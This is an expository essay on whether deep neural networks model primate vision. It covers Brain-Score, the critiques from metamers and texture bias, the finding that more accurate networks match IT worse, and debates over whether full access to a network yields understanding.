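Which model best matches the brain can depend on the measure used. *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* compared modern networks with HMAX, a hand-designed model from 1999. For V1, HMAX scored highest on representational similarity and was indistinguishable from the best on a test that paired single units with small blocks of brain tissue. The modern networks were better for IT.

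Figures from different protocols aren't comparable either. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, far above anything in the 2014 paper. The V4 figure has a standard deviation of 0.30, so some of the corrected values were probably above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. This can happen because the correction divides by an estimate.

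### Brain-Score

A shared set of tests removes some of this confusion. Martin Schrimpf started one, Brain-Score, as a doctoral project at MIT. Researchers upload a network, and the platform compares it with brain recordings and people's choices across dozens of datasets, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. The founding paper, *Brain-Score*, calls networks "mechanistic hypotheses" about the brain's network. It found that some small networks were more brain-like than many of the best performers on ImageNet, and described its scoring system as far from complete.

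*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the core tests. The V1 and V2 tests use recordings of about a hundred neurons in each area, made with 315 texture images. The V4 and IT tests use recordings from 88 and 168 electrodes, respectively, made with 2,560 images. The platform fits the linear map on 90 per cent of the images, tests it on the other 10 per cent, and repeats this ten times. A behavioral test checks whether the network confuses the same objects that primates confuse.

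Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch to find out whether scale would close the gap. With increasing compute $C$, measured in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the neural and behavioral scores followed these curves:

$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}\qquad S_{\text{behavior}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

The neural score never passes 0.48, however large $C$ gets. The behavioral score approaches 1, but by this formula, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Adding images helped more than adding parameters, and with enough images the different architectures reached similar scores. Some convolutional networks had fairly high neural scores before any training, so part of the match comes from the network's design rather than the task. The choice of training images also mattered, since training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match.

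So the trend that Yamins and colleagues found, in which better recognition went with better prediction of neurons, no longer holds for networks of the usual kind. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that in some cases the trend has reversed. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling current designs won't give better models of the ventral stream. *Scaling brain models* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extends their work to eight datasets and four recording methods, and also varies how much neural data is used to tune the network and to fit the map.

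A high rank on the leaderboard is hard to interpret. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined 80 models on 69 of the platform's measures and found that the measures correlated with one another at only 0.198 on average. Differences in behavior explained 95 per cent of the variance in the overall average, and differences in neural predictivity explained 33 per cent. (The two overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100.) A network could therefore rise in the ranking by making more human-like mistakes, without matching any neuron better. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) objects that such metrics only rank models against each other, without an absolute standard for a good one. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues note in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* that the widely used benchmarks rely mainly on recordings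 from passive viewing, in which the animal or person only looks.

### Judging the approach by its progress

Doerig and colleagues argue that the plateau and the other known differences between networks and people don't refute the approach, because it is a research programme rather than a single hypothesis. They take this idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that each programme has a core of assumptions that scientists don't test directly, surrounded by a belt of specific hypotheses that they do. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before giving up on the laws. A programme is worth continuing while it keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be right, and it is in trouble once its members only patch old failures.

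The core here is the idea that artificial networks, defined by their architecture, training data, objective and learning rule, are the best language for theories of how brains compute. The claim that "AlexNet is a good model of IT" belongs to the belt, so it can be discarded without giving up the core. Doerig and colleagues call the failures signposts, not roadblocks, and they can point to several that led to progress. Purely feedforward networks couldn't reproduce how neural responses change over time, and adding recurrent connections helped. Models also stopped depending on labels. Networks have produced successful predictions too. Researchers derived a map of object properties from a network's late layers and found that it also described IT cells in a stretch of cortex where nobody had identified any clear preference.

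I find the history more persuasive than the philosophy alone would be, because you can defend almost any approach by saying its failures show where to go next.

Doerig and colleagues note that a large enough network can in principle imitate any system of rules, so the failure of a particular network could not show that networks in general are the wrong language for describing the brain. The test has to be whether research with networks keeps producing predictions. The plateau at 0.48 does not yet settle the question. It will have helped show what to change if new objectives or new kinds of training data get past it, but it will be evidence of stagnation if years of attempts fail. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) make a useful attempt in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*. They train a family of networks without labels and vary the model, the amount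 of training and the type of images separately, to learn which of these factors makes the networks resemble the human brain.

### A match without an explanation

Olah's group wants to know what each unit in InceptionV1 detects and how its weights produce that response. Yamins and colleagues did not need this kind of account. They offered their results as a complement to the older search for explicit descriptions, such as the curves that V4 cells prefer, and argued that a model can predict neurons' responses accurately before anyone has found such a description. Their explanation is that V4 responds as it does because evolution and development selected it to supply what IT needs to recognise objects. That could be true even if nobody ever works out what any unit in the network computes.

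The word "interpretable" is ambiguous about this difference, and Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) separate its two meanings in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*. AI researchers have interpreted a network when they know how its parts contribute to its output, while neuroscientists have interpreted it when they can match its parts to parts of the brain, such as an area or a feedback connection. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is interpretable in the AI sense, whether or not any animal has one. The layer that predicted V4 responses in 2014 is interpretable in the neuroscientific sense, though the match doesn't describe what the layer computes. Kar and colleagues think the two efforts can proceed independently and can share tools such as feature visualization.

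The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that neuroscience and machine learning have exchanged aims. Neuroscientists traditionally looked for causes and machine learning researchers for accurate predictions, but Brain-Score now ranks models of the brain by predictive accuracy, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for causes inside machines. The essay questions whether prediction can replace explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine and also gives some patients headaches, so an algorithm might use the headaches to predict that a patient's Parkinson's symptoms will improve, even though treating the headaches would not affect those symptoms. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) make a similar point using Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions well but were based on a false theory. They warn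 against replacing one black box with another.

Defenders answer the objection that networks are black boxes by pointing out that, although a network has millions of weights, the experimenter chooses only a few things, such as the architecture, the images and the objective. The experimenter can change one of these and see whether the network matches the brain better. Such experiments can show which conditions produce a brain-like response, but not that the network and the brain compute it in the same way.

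*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, in The Transmitter, gives an example from language research of how a good prediction score can mislead. Language models trained only on text predicted activity in parts of the auditory cortex that process the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that tracks the number of sounds. When the researchers located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the prediction failed. They had become suspicious because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In an area that nobody understands, researchers could easily mistake the same coincidence for a shared mechanism.

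## The case that networks and brains see by different means

A network that predicts brain activity well may still use quite different image features from those the brain uses. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes this point central to its case against treating networks as the best models of human sight. It argues that researchers should rely on controlled experiments, which change one property of an image, such as its texture, and check whether networks and people react in the same way. It concludes that networks account for almost no findings from psychology by that standard.

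### How the wrong feature can predict the right response

The language models that predicted activity in the auditory cortex by tracking word length relied on a merely correlated feature. The same thing could happen in vision. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape, firing ten times for anything shaped like a cat and twice for anything shaped like an elephant. A network has a unit that responds only to texture, with an output $a$ of 1 for fur and 0 for wrinkled grey skin. Researchers fit the formula $\hat r=2+8a$ to ordinary photographs, and it predicts the neuron's responses to new photographs perfectly, because real cats have fur and real elephants have wrinkled skin. But the formula fails when the textures are swapped. For a cat shape with elephant skin, it predicts two spikes, while the neuron fires ten times.

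| Picture | Neuron's response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with fur | 10 | 10 |
| Elephant with wrinkled skin | 2 | 2 |
| Cat with wrinkled skin | 10 | 2 |
| Elephant with fur | 2 | 10 |

A few swapped pictures among the test images would lower the score only slightly. If half the pictures show each animal and the swaps fall equally on both, the correlation is the share of normal pictures minus the share of swapped ones. With 5 per cent swapped, the correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the texture unit still accounts for 81 per cent of the variance. With 15 per cent swapped, the correlation is 0.70 and the unit accounts for 49 per cent of the variance, close to what Yamins and colleagues' network achieved in IT. A score of that size therefore can't rule out that their network used texture, though it doesn't show that it did.

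Bowers and colleagues describe simulations in which something similar happened. In one experiment, members of the group added pixels to photographs to indicate each one's category. Networks learned to classify by the added pixels instead of the objects, even when the clue was a single pixel barely visible to people. In later work they compared a network trained on such clues with recordings from macaque IT. When the distances between the clues' positions mirrored the distances between categories in IT, the network's representational similarity score was close to that of networks trained on natural photographs. Neural predictivity also rose sharply when the test images contained the clues, although that result was still unpublished. The experimenters chose the positions to produce the match, so the simulation shows only that a high score is possible without shared features.

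Networks may also predict brain activity well simply because their own activity varies in many independent ways. Elmoznino and Bonner, whom Bowers and colleagues cite, counted how many independent directions of variation it takes to describe most of a layer's activity. Layers with more of these directions better predicted activity in macaque IT and human visual cortex, even after they controlled for layer size, depth and type of training. A weighted sum of more varied features can fit more patterns, whether or not the brain uses those features.

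The evidence for a match also came from few animals. At the time, Brain-Score's IT tests used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people with a more powerful design and new images, early layers matched V1 for familiar objects, but later layers did not match later areas. For unfamiliar objects, no layer matched well. This conflicts with other studies, which reported that early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later ones.

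Bowers and colleagues also question the explanation usually given with the scores, that visual areas respond as they do because animals need to recognise objects. They argue that vision serves to reconstruct the objects in the world, which helps with reasoning about them as well as recognising them. Evolution also rarely works towards a single goal. In one set of simulations, virtual robots walked further when selection rewarded new behaviour than when it rewarded walking far. Training a network only to classify may therefore be the wrong way to produce a visual system, even if the network classifies well.

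### Cats with elephant skin

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. People mostly went by shape, so they called a cat with an elephant's skin a cat. In the example that Bowers and colleagues reproduce, a network trained on natural images answered "elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers, which together accounted for 99.9 per cent. CORnet-S, which its developers had called the best current model of the ventral stream because of its Brain-Score, also relied mostly on texture.

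Newer training methods have reduced the difference. Networks rely more on shape after training on images with altered textures, and some architectural changes have a similar effect. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, performs better on degraded images than smaller networks. In a commentary on the article, Wichmann and colleagues note that a transformer trained on four billion images does much better on behavioral tests.

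Getting more pictures right doesn't mean getting the same pictures wrong, however. Error consistency measures how often two observers succeed or fail on the same images, beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a person and a network are each right on 80 per cent of images, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. For pictures reduced to their edges, Bowers and colleagues report a value of 0.17 for the ten leading networks on Brain-Score at the time. In this example, 0.17 would mean agreement on about 73 per cent of images, only five points more than chance.

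Networks can also rely on shape differently from people. Baker and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes, which contain no texture, and the networks recognised some of them. Making the outlines jagged, which destroys local detail but keeps the overall form, greatly reduced the networks' accuracy. Rearranging the parts of the silhouettes reduced it less, whereas people had more trouble with the rearranged silhouettes than with the jagged ones.

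People also pay close attention to how parts relate. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people simple figures made of lines and then altered them. People rarely accepted a figure as the original if one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but they often did if the relations stayed the same, even though more pixels had changed. Networks accepted both kinds of altered figure, even after training on such relations.

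In another experiment, people judge whether the upper of two short vertical lines is shifted to the left or right of the lower one. A square around the lines makes this harder, but adding more squares makes it easier again, apparently because people see the squares as a group, separate from the lines. Standard networks don't reproduce this pattern, though LAMINART, a model designed to group parts of a scene, reproduces some of it.

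### What the defenders of networks replied

Cambridge University Press lists 29 commentaries on the article. Several commentators took it as a call to abandon networks, but Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they meant this in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. The first approach they recommend, which many of their critics also want, is to keep networks that recognise photographs and change their training, objectives and architectures until the networks reproduce experimental results.

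Researchers disagree about whether a model of vision must be able to process photographs. Spratling calls this a minimum requirement, and Love and Mok mock a return to "toy models" for "toy problems". Bowers and colleagues answer that models should be judged by how well they explain findings. Their example is JIM, an older network that recognises only simple line drawings but, like people, is sensitive to the relations between parts. Brain-Score's tests can't be run on JIM. I think both sides have identified a real weakness. JIM might fail on ordinary, cluttered scenes, and the networks that can handle such scenes may be relying on clues that people ignore.

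Golan and colleagues defend tests with many natural images because controlled experiments can leave out the difficulty of seeing under realistic conditions. They accept that natural-image tests may not distinguish between rival mechanisms, and want models to pass both kinds of test. DiCarlo and colleagues, who include developers of Brain-Score, ask what better model the critics have to offer. They also plan to add an experiment by Baker and Elder on the overall arrangement of shapes, and say that some networks perform within the range of human data, although Baker and Elder found that all four networks they tested failed. Bowers and colleagues welcome the addition, but say that their main objection, that misleading clues in the images may produce the good scores, goes unanswered in the reply.

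Love and Mok point to experiments by Sexton and Love that go beyond correlation. Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with linearly transformed recordings of brain activity, then let the remaining layers classify the image. The network still recognised objects more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to under 10 in one experiment and from about 58 per cent to under 2 in another. The network can therefore use some information from the brain, but this could be true even if the brain's activity represented shape and the network's represented texture.

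The critics acknowledge some successes in controlled experiments. Networks trained without labels reproduced human illusions of gloss, while networks trained with labels didn't. Networks trained on ImageNet were also sensitive to many of the shape properties that are important in a leading psychological theory. The shape result surprised Bowers and colleagues, who repeated the experiment and got the same result.

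### Images that only the network recognises

Recognising an object requires ignoring some differences between images, such as changes in a cat's pose or lighting. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks ignore the same differences as people.

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response in some system. For a layer that does nothing but add two pixels, the pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) are metamers, because both give 8, and no later layer can tell them apart. To make a metamer for a real network, the researchers recorded the activity that a natural image $x_0$ produced at some stage $k$. Then, as in feature visualization, they adjusted an image of random noise, this time to minimise

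$$\lVert f_k(x)-f_k(x_0)\rVert$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the activity that the new image $x$ produces at that stage. (They used a normalised version of this distance.) They kept a metamer only if its activity matched far better than that of randomly paired images, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, a task in which guessing succeeds about 6 per cent of the time.

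The first experiment tested 22 people on metamers from five standard networks, including those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction. A second tested 21 people on metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. In both, people recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original images, but their performance fell from stage to stage until it was close to guessing. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks recognised them as easily as the natural images. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

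Feather and colleagues then tested several explanations. Networks trained without labels also produced unrecognisable late metamers, so labelled training isn't the cause. Texture bias doesn't explain it either, because two networks trained to depend less on texture did no better than ordinary ones. Adversarial training helped. It teaches a network to label training images correctly even after an algorithm has made tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. People recognised the resulting metamers more often, but late ones remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network.

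Brain-Score mostly did not capture these differences. Across 26 networks, the researchers compared how well people recognised metamers from a network stage with how well that stage predicted responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the IT measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92.

The results also support Olah's caution about the constraints used in feature visualization. Feather and colleagues warn that constraints that make images look natural can hide how much a network's responses differ from human perception. When they added one such constraint, for smoothness, to the process of making metamers for AlexNet, people recognised more of the images, but still far fewer than they did with natural images.

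Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late metamers either, and the ones they couldn't recognise tended to be the ones people couldn't. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the quirks of individual networks rather than a way of seeing that all networks share. Individual people might have quirks too, but nobody can compute a person's metamers without far better access to the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that the networks' quirks are not inevitable, because changes in training and architecture reduced them. They also note that a network's features could exist in the brain even if people can't recognise its metamers. That failure shows only that the features aren't enough to explain how people recognise things.

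### More accurate networks, poorer matches

If these differences were just due to immature technology, they should shrink as networks improve. Linsley and colleagues (2025) compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with three measures of their similarity to primates. On all three, similarity rose with accuracy at first, then fell.

| Measure | What the researchers compared | Network at the turning point |
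|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score for IT | Predicted and recorded responses to images | VOneGRCNN-52e, at about 70 per cent accuracy |
| Mapped IT recordings | Predicted and recorded responses to different parts of an image | TResNet |
| ClickMe | Parts of an image that matter to networks and to people | A wide ResNet-50 with adversarial training |

Before each turning point, more accurate networks were also more like primates. After it, even the best-matching networks became less similar to primates as accuracy rose. On Brain-Score, networks at the peak explained about half of the variance in IT.

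The mapped recordings come from an earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023). Two monkeys each viewed 14 images, which appeared in many positions so that every part passed through the recorded neurons' receptive fields. The researchers tested 135 networks on 95 neurons. A small network with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9 per cent. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

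The 2025 paper extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from a public library whose final training was on ImageNet. To measure human accuracy, it used a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image, on which five people had worked for a year. It found that 111 networks scored within the human range and four scored above it. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

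Twenty-eight images is a very small sample, and the neurons came from patches of IT that researchers had located by their response to faces. The same decline appears on Brain-Score, which uses thousands of images of other objects, so the small sample is less likely to explain the result.

In the game ClickMe, people mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with maps of how strongly each pixel affects a network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less closely, and made more use of background textures and even labels in the picture. People may not know exactly what they rely on, but the regions they marked helped other people recognise the objects more than eye-catching regions did.

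The researchers also looked for design choices that might explain the change. Among less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training images predicted IT better. Among more accurate ones, none of the factors they examined (architecture, number of layers, number of parameters and training data) explained which networks predicted IT better.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau instead of a decline, although their formula can only rise or level off, so it couldn't have described one. The evidence for a plateau is still firmer than the evidence for a decline, because they trained their own networks under controlled conditions. The networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, so something other than accuracy could have caused the decline.

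### Whether better training would be enough

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms*, accept much of Bowers's diagnosis. Their best evidence that the architecture isn't the main problem comes from a method called harmonization, which adds a term to the usual training objective:

$$L=L_{\text{recognition}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert P_i(m_{\text{network}})-P_i(m_{\text{human}})\rVert$$

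The maps $m$ show which pixels matter to the network and to people, and $\lambda$ sets how much their agreement counts. $P_i$ blurs the maps to different degrees so that both coarse and fine agreement count. Linsley and colleagues trained six ordinary architectures this way, using ClickMe maps for 200,000 images. In both monkeys, the harmonized networks predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the other networks did.

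A standard architecture can therefore learn to rely on parts of an image closer to those people use, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do so without being shown them. Linsley and colleagues consider it harder to find the principles behind human vision. They propose training networks on data closer to an infant's experience, with objects seen from changing viewpoints over time, and with objectives suited to acting in a moving world. Earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results, and no objective for learning without labels had yet produced a better model of primate vision.

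Experiments give Bowers and colleagues reason to doubt that training will be enough. In one study, people and networks learned categories of new objects that they could identify either by shape or by another clue, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, while networks preferred the other clues, some of which people couldn't learn at all. Earlier training that favoured shape didn't change the networks' preference, even when the experimenters froze 49 of a network's 50 layers to preserve what it had learned. Bowers and colleagues suspect that networks will need new mechanisms to represent relations between parts.

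Architecture also made a difference in the metamer experiments. Many networks shrink their feature maps without first smoothing them, which can turn fine detail into false patterns. When Feather and colleagues corrected this in AlexNet, people recognised metamers from its intermediate stages much more easily, but those from the final stages were hardly easier to recognise. Better training is still a reasonable way to try to change which parts of a picture a network uses, but the evidence suggests changing the architecture too.

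The similarity between a network's first layer and V1 is compatible with all these differences. An edge filter can help detect fur or trace a cat's outline, so a system that relies on texture and one that relies on shape can start with the same filters and combine them differently. People's ability to recognise metamers made from a network's early layers doesn't prove that the first stages work alike, because those layers discard so little of the image that almost any system would recognise the metamers. Even an exact match between an early unit and a V1 cell wouldn't show how either system recognises a cat.

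## The case that complete access does not yield understanding

A researcher can read and change every part of a network to find out how it recognises a cat. Olah's case depends on this access leading to an explanation. Some neuroscientists doubt that it will, because they think their field lacks concepts and sound ways of reasoning from data more than it lacks data. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, predicted that molecular tools could improve recording so much that the difficulty would shift from obtaining data to interpreting it.

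Gao and Ganguli (2015) argued in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* that complete access to artificial networks had not yielded understanding. Researchers already knew a network's connections, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and every training example, but they still could not meaningfully explain how the network worked or say what would count as a good explanation.

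### Three video games on a simulated chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's methods on a machine that people understand, the MOS 6502. This early microprocessor was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the console's games, and it gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

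Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. They simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so the chip only started each one up.

Electrical engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit that does the adding is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore judge each method by how much of this account it recovered.

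They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm developed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. Some of the types matched real roles, such as storing a value between ticks of the chip's clock. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and the sorting didn't show how the processor computes anything.

Jonas and Kording then lesioned the transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the reasoning researchers often apply to brain lesions, some of those 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors", specialised for that game.

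The games are programs stored in memory, and the transistors do the same simple jobs for all of them, so no transistor is specific to one game. Suppose a fault stops an adder from carrying a 1 out of the last binary digit. Then 2 + 1 (10 + 01 in binary) still gives 3, because there is nothing to carry, but 1 + 1 (01 + 01) gives 0. The fault matters only when both numbers are odd. If Donkey Kong happens to add two odd numbers before its first frame and the other two games don't, the fault will stop only Donkey Kong. A researcher who tested a fourth game might find that it needed the same transistor.

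Recording from the transistors was just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spiking against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting the brightness. Their activity probably followed the stage of the game instead.

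The remaining analyses looked at many transistors together.

| Method | Result on the chip | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in brains | The pattern gives little idea of what the transistors do |
| Average activity of a region, as in brain-wave recordings | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
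| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, a store for results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The influence runs in both directions |
| Dimensionality reduction, which summarised all 3,510 transistors as six patterns | Some patterns followed the clock or the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

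Jonas and Kording blame both the methods and the choice of behaviors. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once. If they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, the lesions would have been much more informative. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have searched for one.

### How far the comparison with a chip holds

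A small team designed the 6502 chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Brains also do far more in parallel, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and advise caution about generalising from the chip. But they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since its parts are few, identical and free of noise.

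Another difference between the chip and artificial networks that affects the lesion result is that a processor can run any program. Whatever is special about Donkey Kong is in the memory, which Jonas and Kording didn't lesion. A trained network has no separate program. Its knowledge of ski resorts is in its weights, so a unit can specialise in ski resorts, as some did in Bau and colleagues' network, but a transistor can't specialise in a game. That network also tolerated damage better than the chip. It could still recognise ski resorts with most of a layer missing, while about 44 per cent of the chip's transistors were individually essential to all three games.

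The failure on the chip therefore doesn't show that lesion experiments will give misleading results in networks. It does weaken the common inference that a brain area has no explanation if the standard methods fail to find one. Those methods missed the chip's explanation, which is complete and fits in a textbook.

### When a network cannot be summarised

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) raise a different worry, that a trained network may have no short explanation. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and the people who write that code understand it. But training then produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could say how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

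They argue that a person can only understand a description compact enough to take in. They also propose a demanding test of success, that a good description of a trained network would let engineers write a program that performs as well, without training anything.

On this view, explaining a network $f$ means finding a much shorter procedure $g$ that nearly always gives the same answer:

$$L(g)\ll L(f)\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[g(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon$$

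Here $L$ is the length of a description in bits, and $\varepsilon$ is how much disagreement the researcher will accept. People must also be able to read $g$, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet couldn't readily be reduced below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for anyone to read.

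Their example of something compressible is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No similarly short set of rules is known for Go, though people have tried for centuries to reduce it to instructions. Any small set of rules still leaves out a lot of useful information.

A short summary of a skill works well when a few rules provide most of the skill. Suppose a skill consists of a million rules, and the $k$-th most useful rule contributes in proportion to $1/k$. The first ten rules then provide about 20 per cent of the skill, and the first thousand only 52 per cent, so a short summary would leave out too much. If each rule instead supplied half of whatever was still missing, ten rules would provide 99.9 per cent.

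Some things have no shorter description. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-9}$ descriptions that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened that much. Training produces weights that are far from random, so this count doesn't settle whether a trained network has a shorter description. Lillicrap and Kording argue instead from what the weights have to store. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, each with its own collection of facts.

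Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth.

They therefore recommend studying the compact part, which for a network is its architecture, objective and learning rule. The brain's equivalent is its anatomy and its rules of development and learning. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, while the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses could hold more than 16,000 times as much at just one bit each. They want neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

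The training recipe is short only if you leave out the data, though. InceptionV1 was trained on 1.2 million photographs. Its 6.8 million weights take up about 27 megabytes at four bytes each, or about 23 bytes per photograph, so they are far more compact than the photographs. Someone who understands the code but can't take in all those photographs still can't work out from the recipe what a particular unit will do.

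A network that is incompressible as a whole can still have parts that people can summarise. For example, the method for finding a balloon's edge might have a short description even if the facts about balloons do not. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this, and expect compact models to work where the world itself is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Gao and Ganguli give an artificial example, a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose wiring confines its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe the state of all the neurons.

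Later research on training gives some further reason for hope. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right. The network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a rule. This suggests that training can do more than accumulate details, but what remains may still be too long for a person to follow. The paper also calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

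Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that explanation is impossible, but they don't claim to have one. They also suggest that brains might be easier to understand than networks, perhaps because brains are more modular, and that a future AI might understand a network that no human can.

### Whether better predictions cost understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists have been accepting models they can't understand in order to get accurate ones. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility, which a theory passes if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A simple linear model of a visual neuron passes because it is easy to see that more light on the excitatory part of the receptive field will increase the response. An oracle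 that gave perfect predictions without reasons would fail the test.

One of her two cases is the decoding of arm movements from the motor cortex, which researchers use to control robotic limbs. An algorithm from 1986 treats each neuron as voting for the direction of movement it prefers:

$$\hat{\mathbf v}=\sum_i(r_i-b_i)\,\mathbf u_i$$

Here $r_i$ is neuron $i$'s firing rate, $b_i$ its average rate and $\mathbf u_i$ its preferred direction. If the neurons that prefer rightward movement fire more, the predicted movement shifts to the right, which is easy to see without a computer. The algorithm rests on false assumptions but was surprisingly useful. Later researchers trained a recurrent network to do the same job. Its predictions were more accurate, but its method was hidden in the weights. Chirimuuta finds the same trend in models of the visual system. She limits the claim to models meant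 to capture what neurons compute.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a recent parallel from astronomy, in which a transformer learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but failed to uncover the laws that govern them. The essay also gives an example from neuroscience in which prediction and understanding went together. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a neuron's electrical impulse with four variables and a handful of other numbers, and their equations made successful predictions.

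Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps people understand the brain. Scientists want to understand the brain, and a difficult model can help them do that if they are willing to analyse it. Crook and Kästner distinguish two reasons why a network is opaque. The first is that training doesn't supply an explanation, though researchers may be able to extract one afterwards. The second is that the extracted explanation may be complicated, which Chirimuuta thinks is enough by itself to preserve the trade-off. She argues that even if a network's equations were written out, they would have many more terms than those of the older models, and the terms would be nonlinear.

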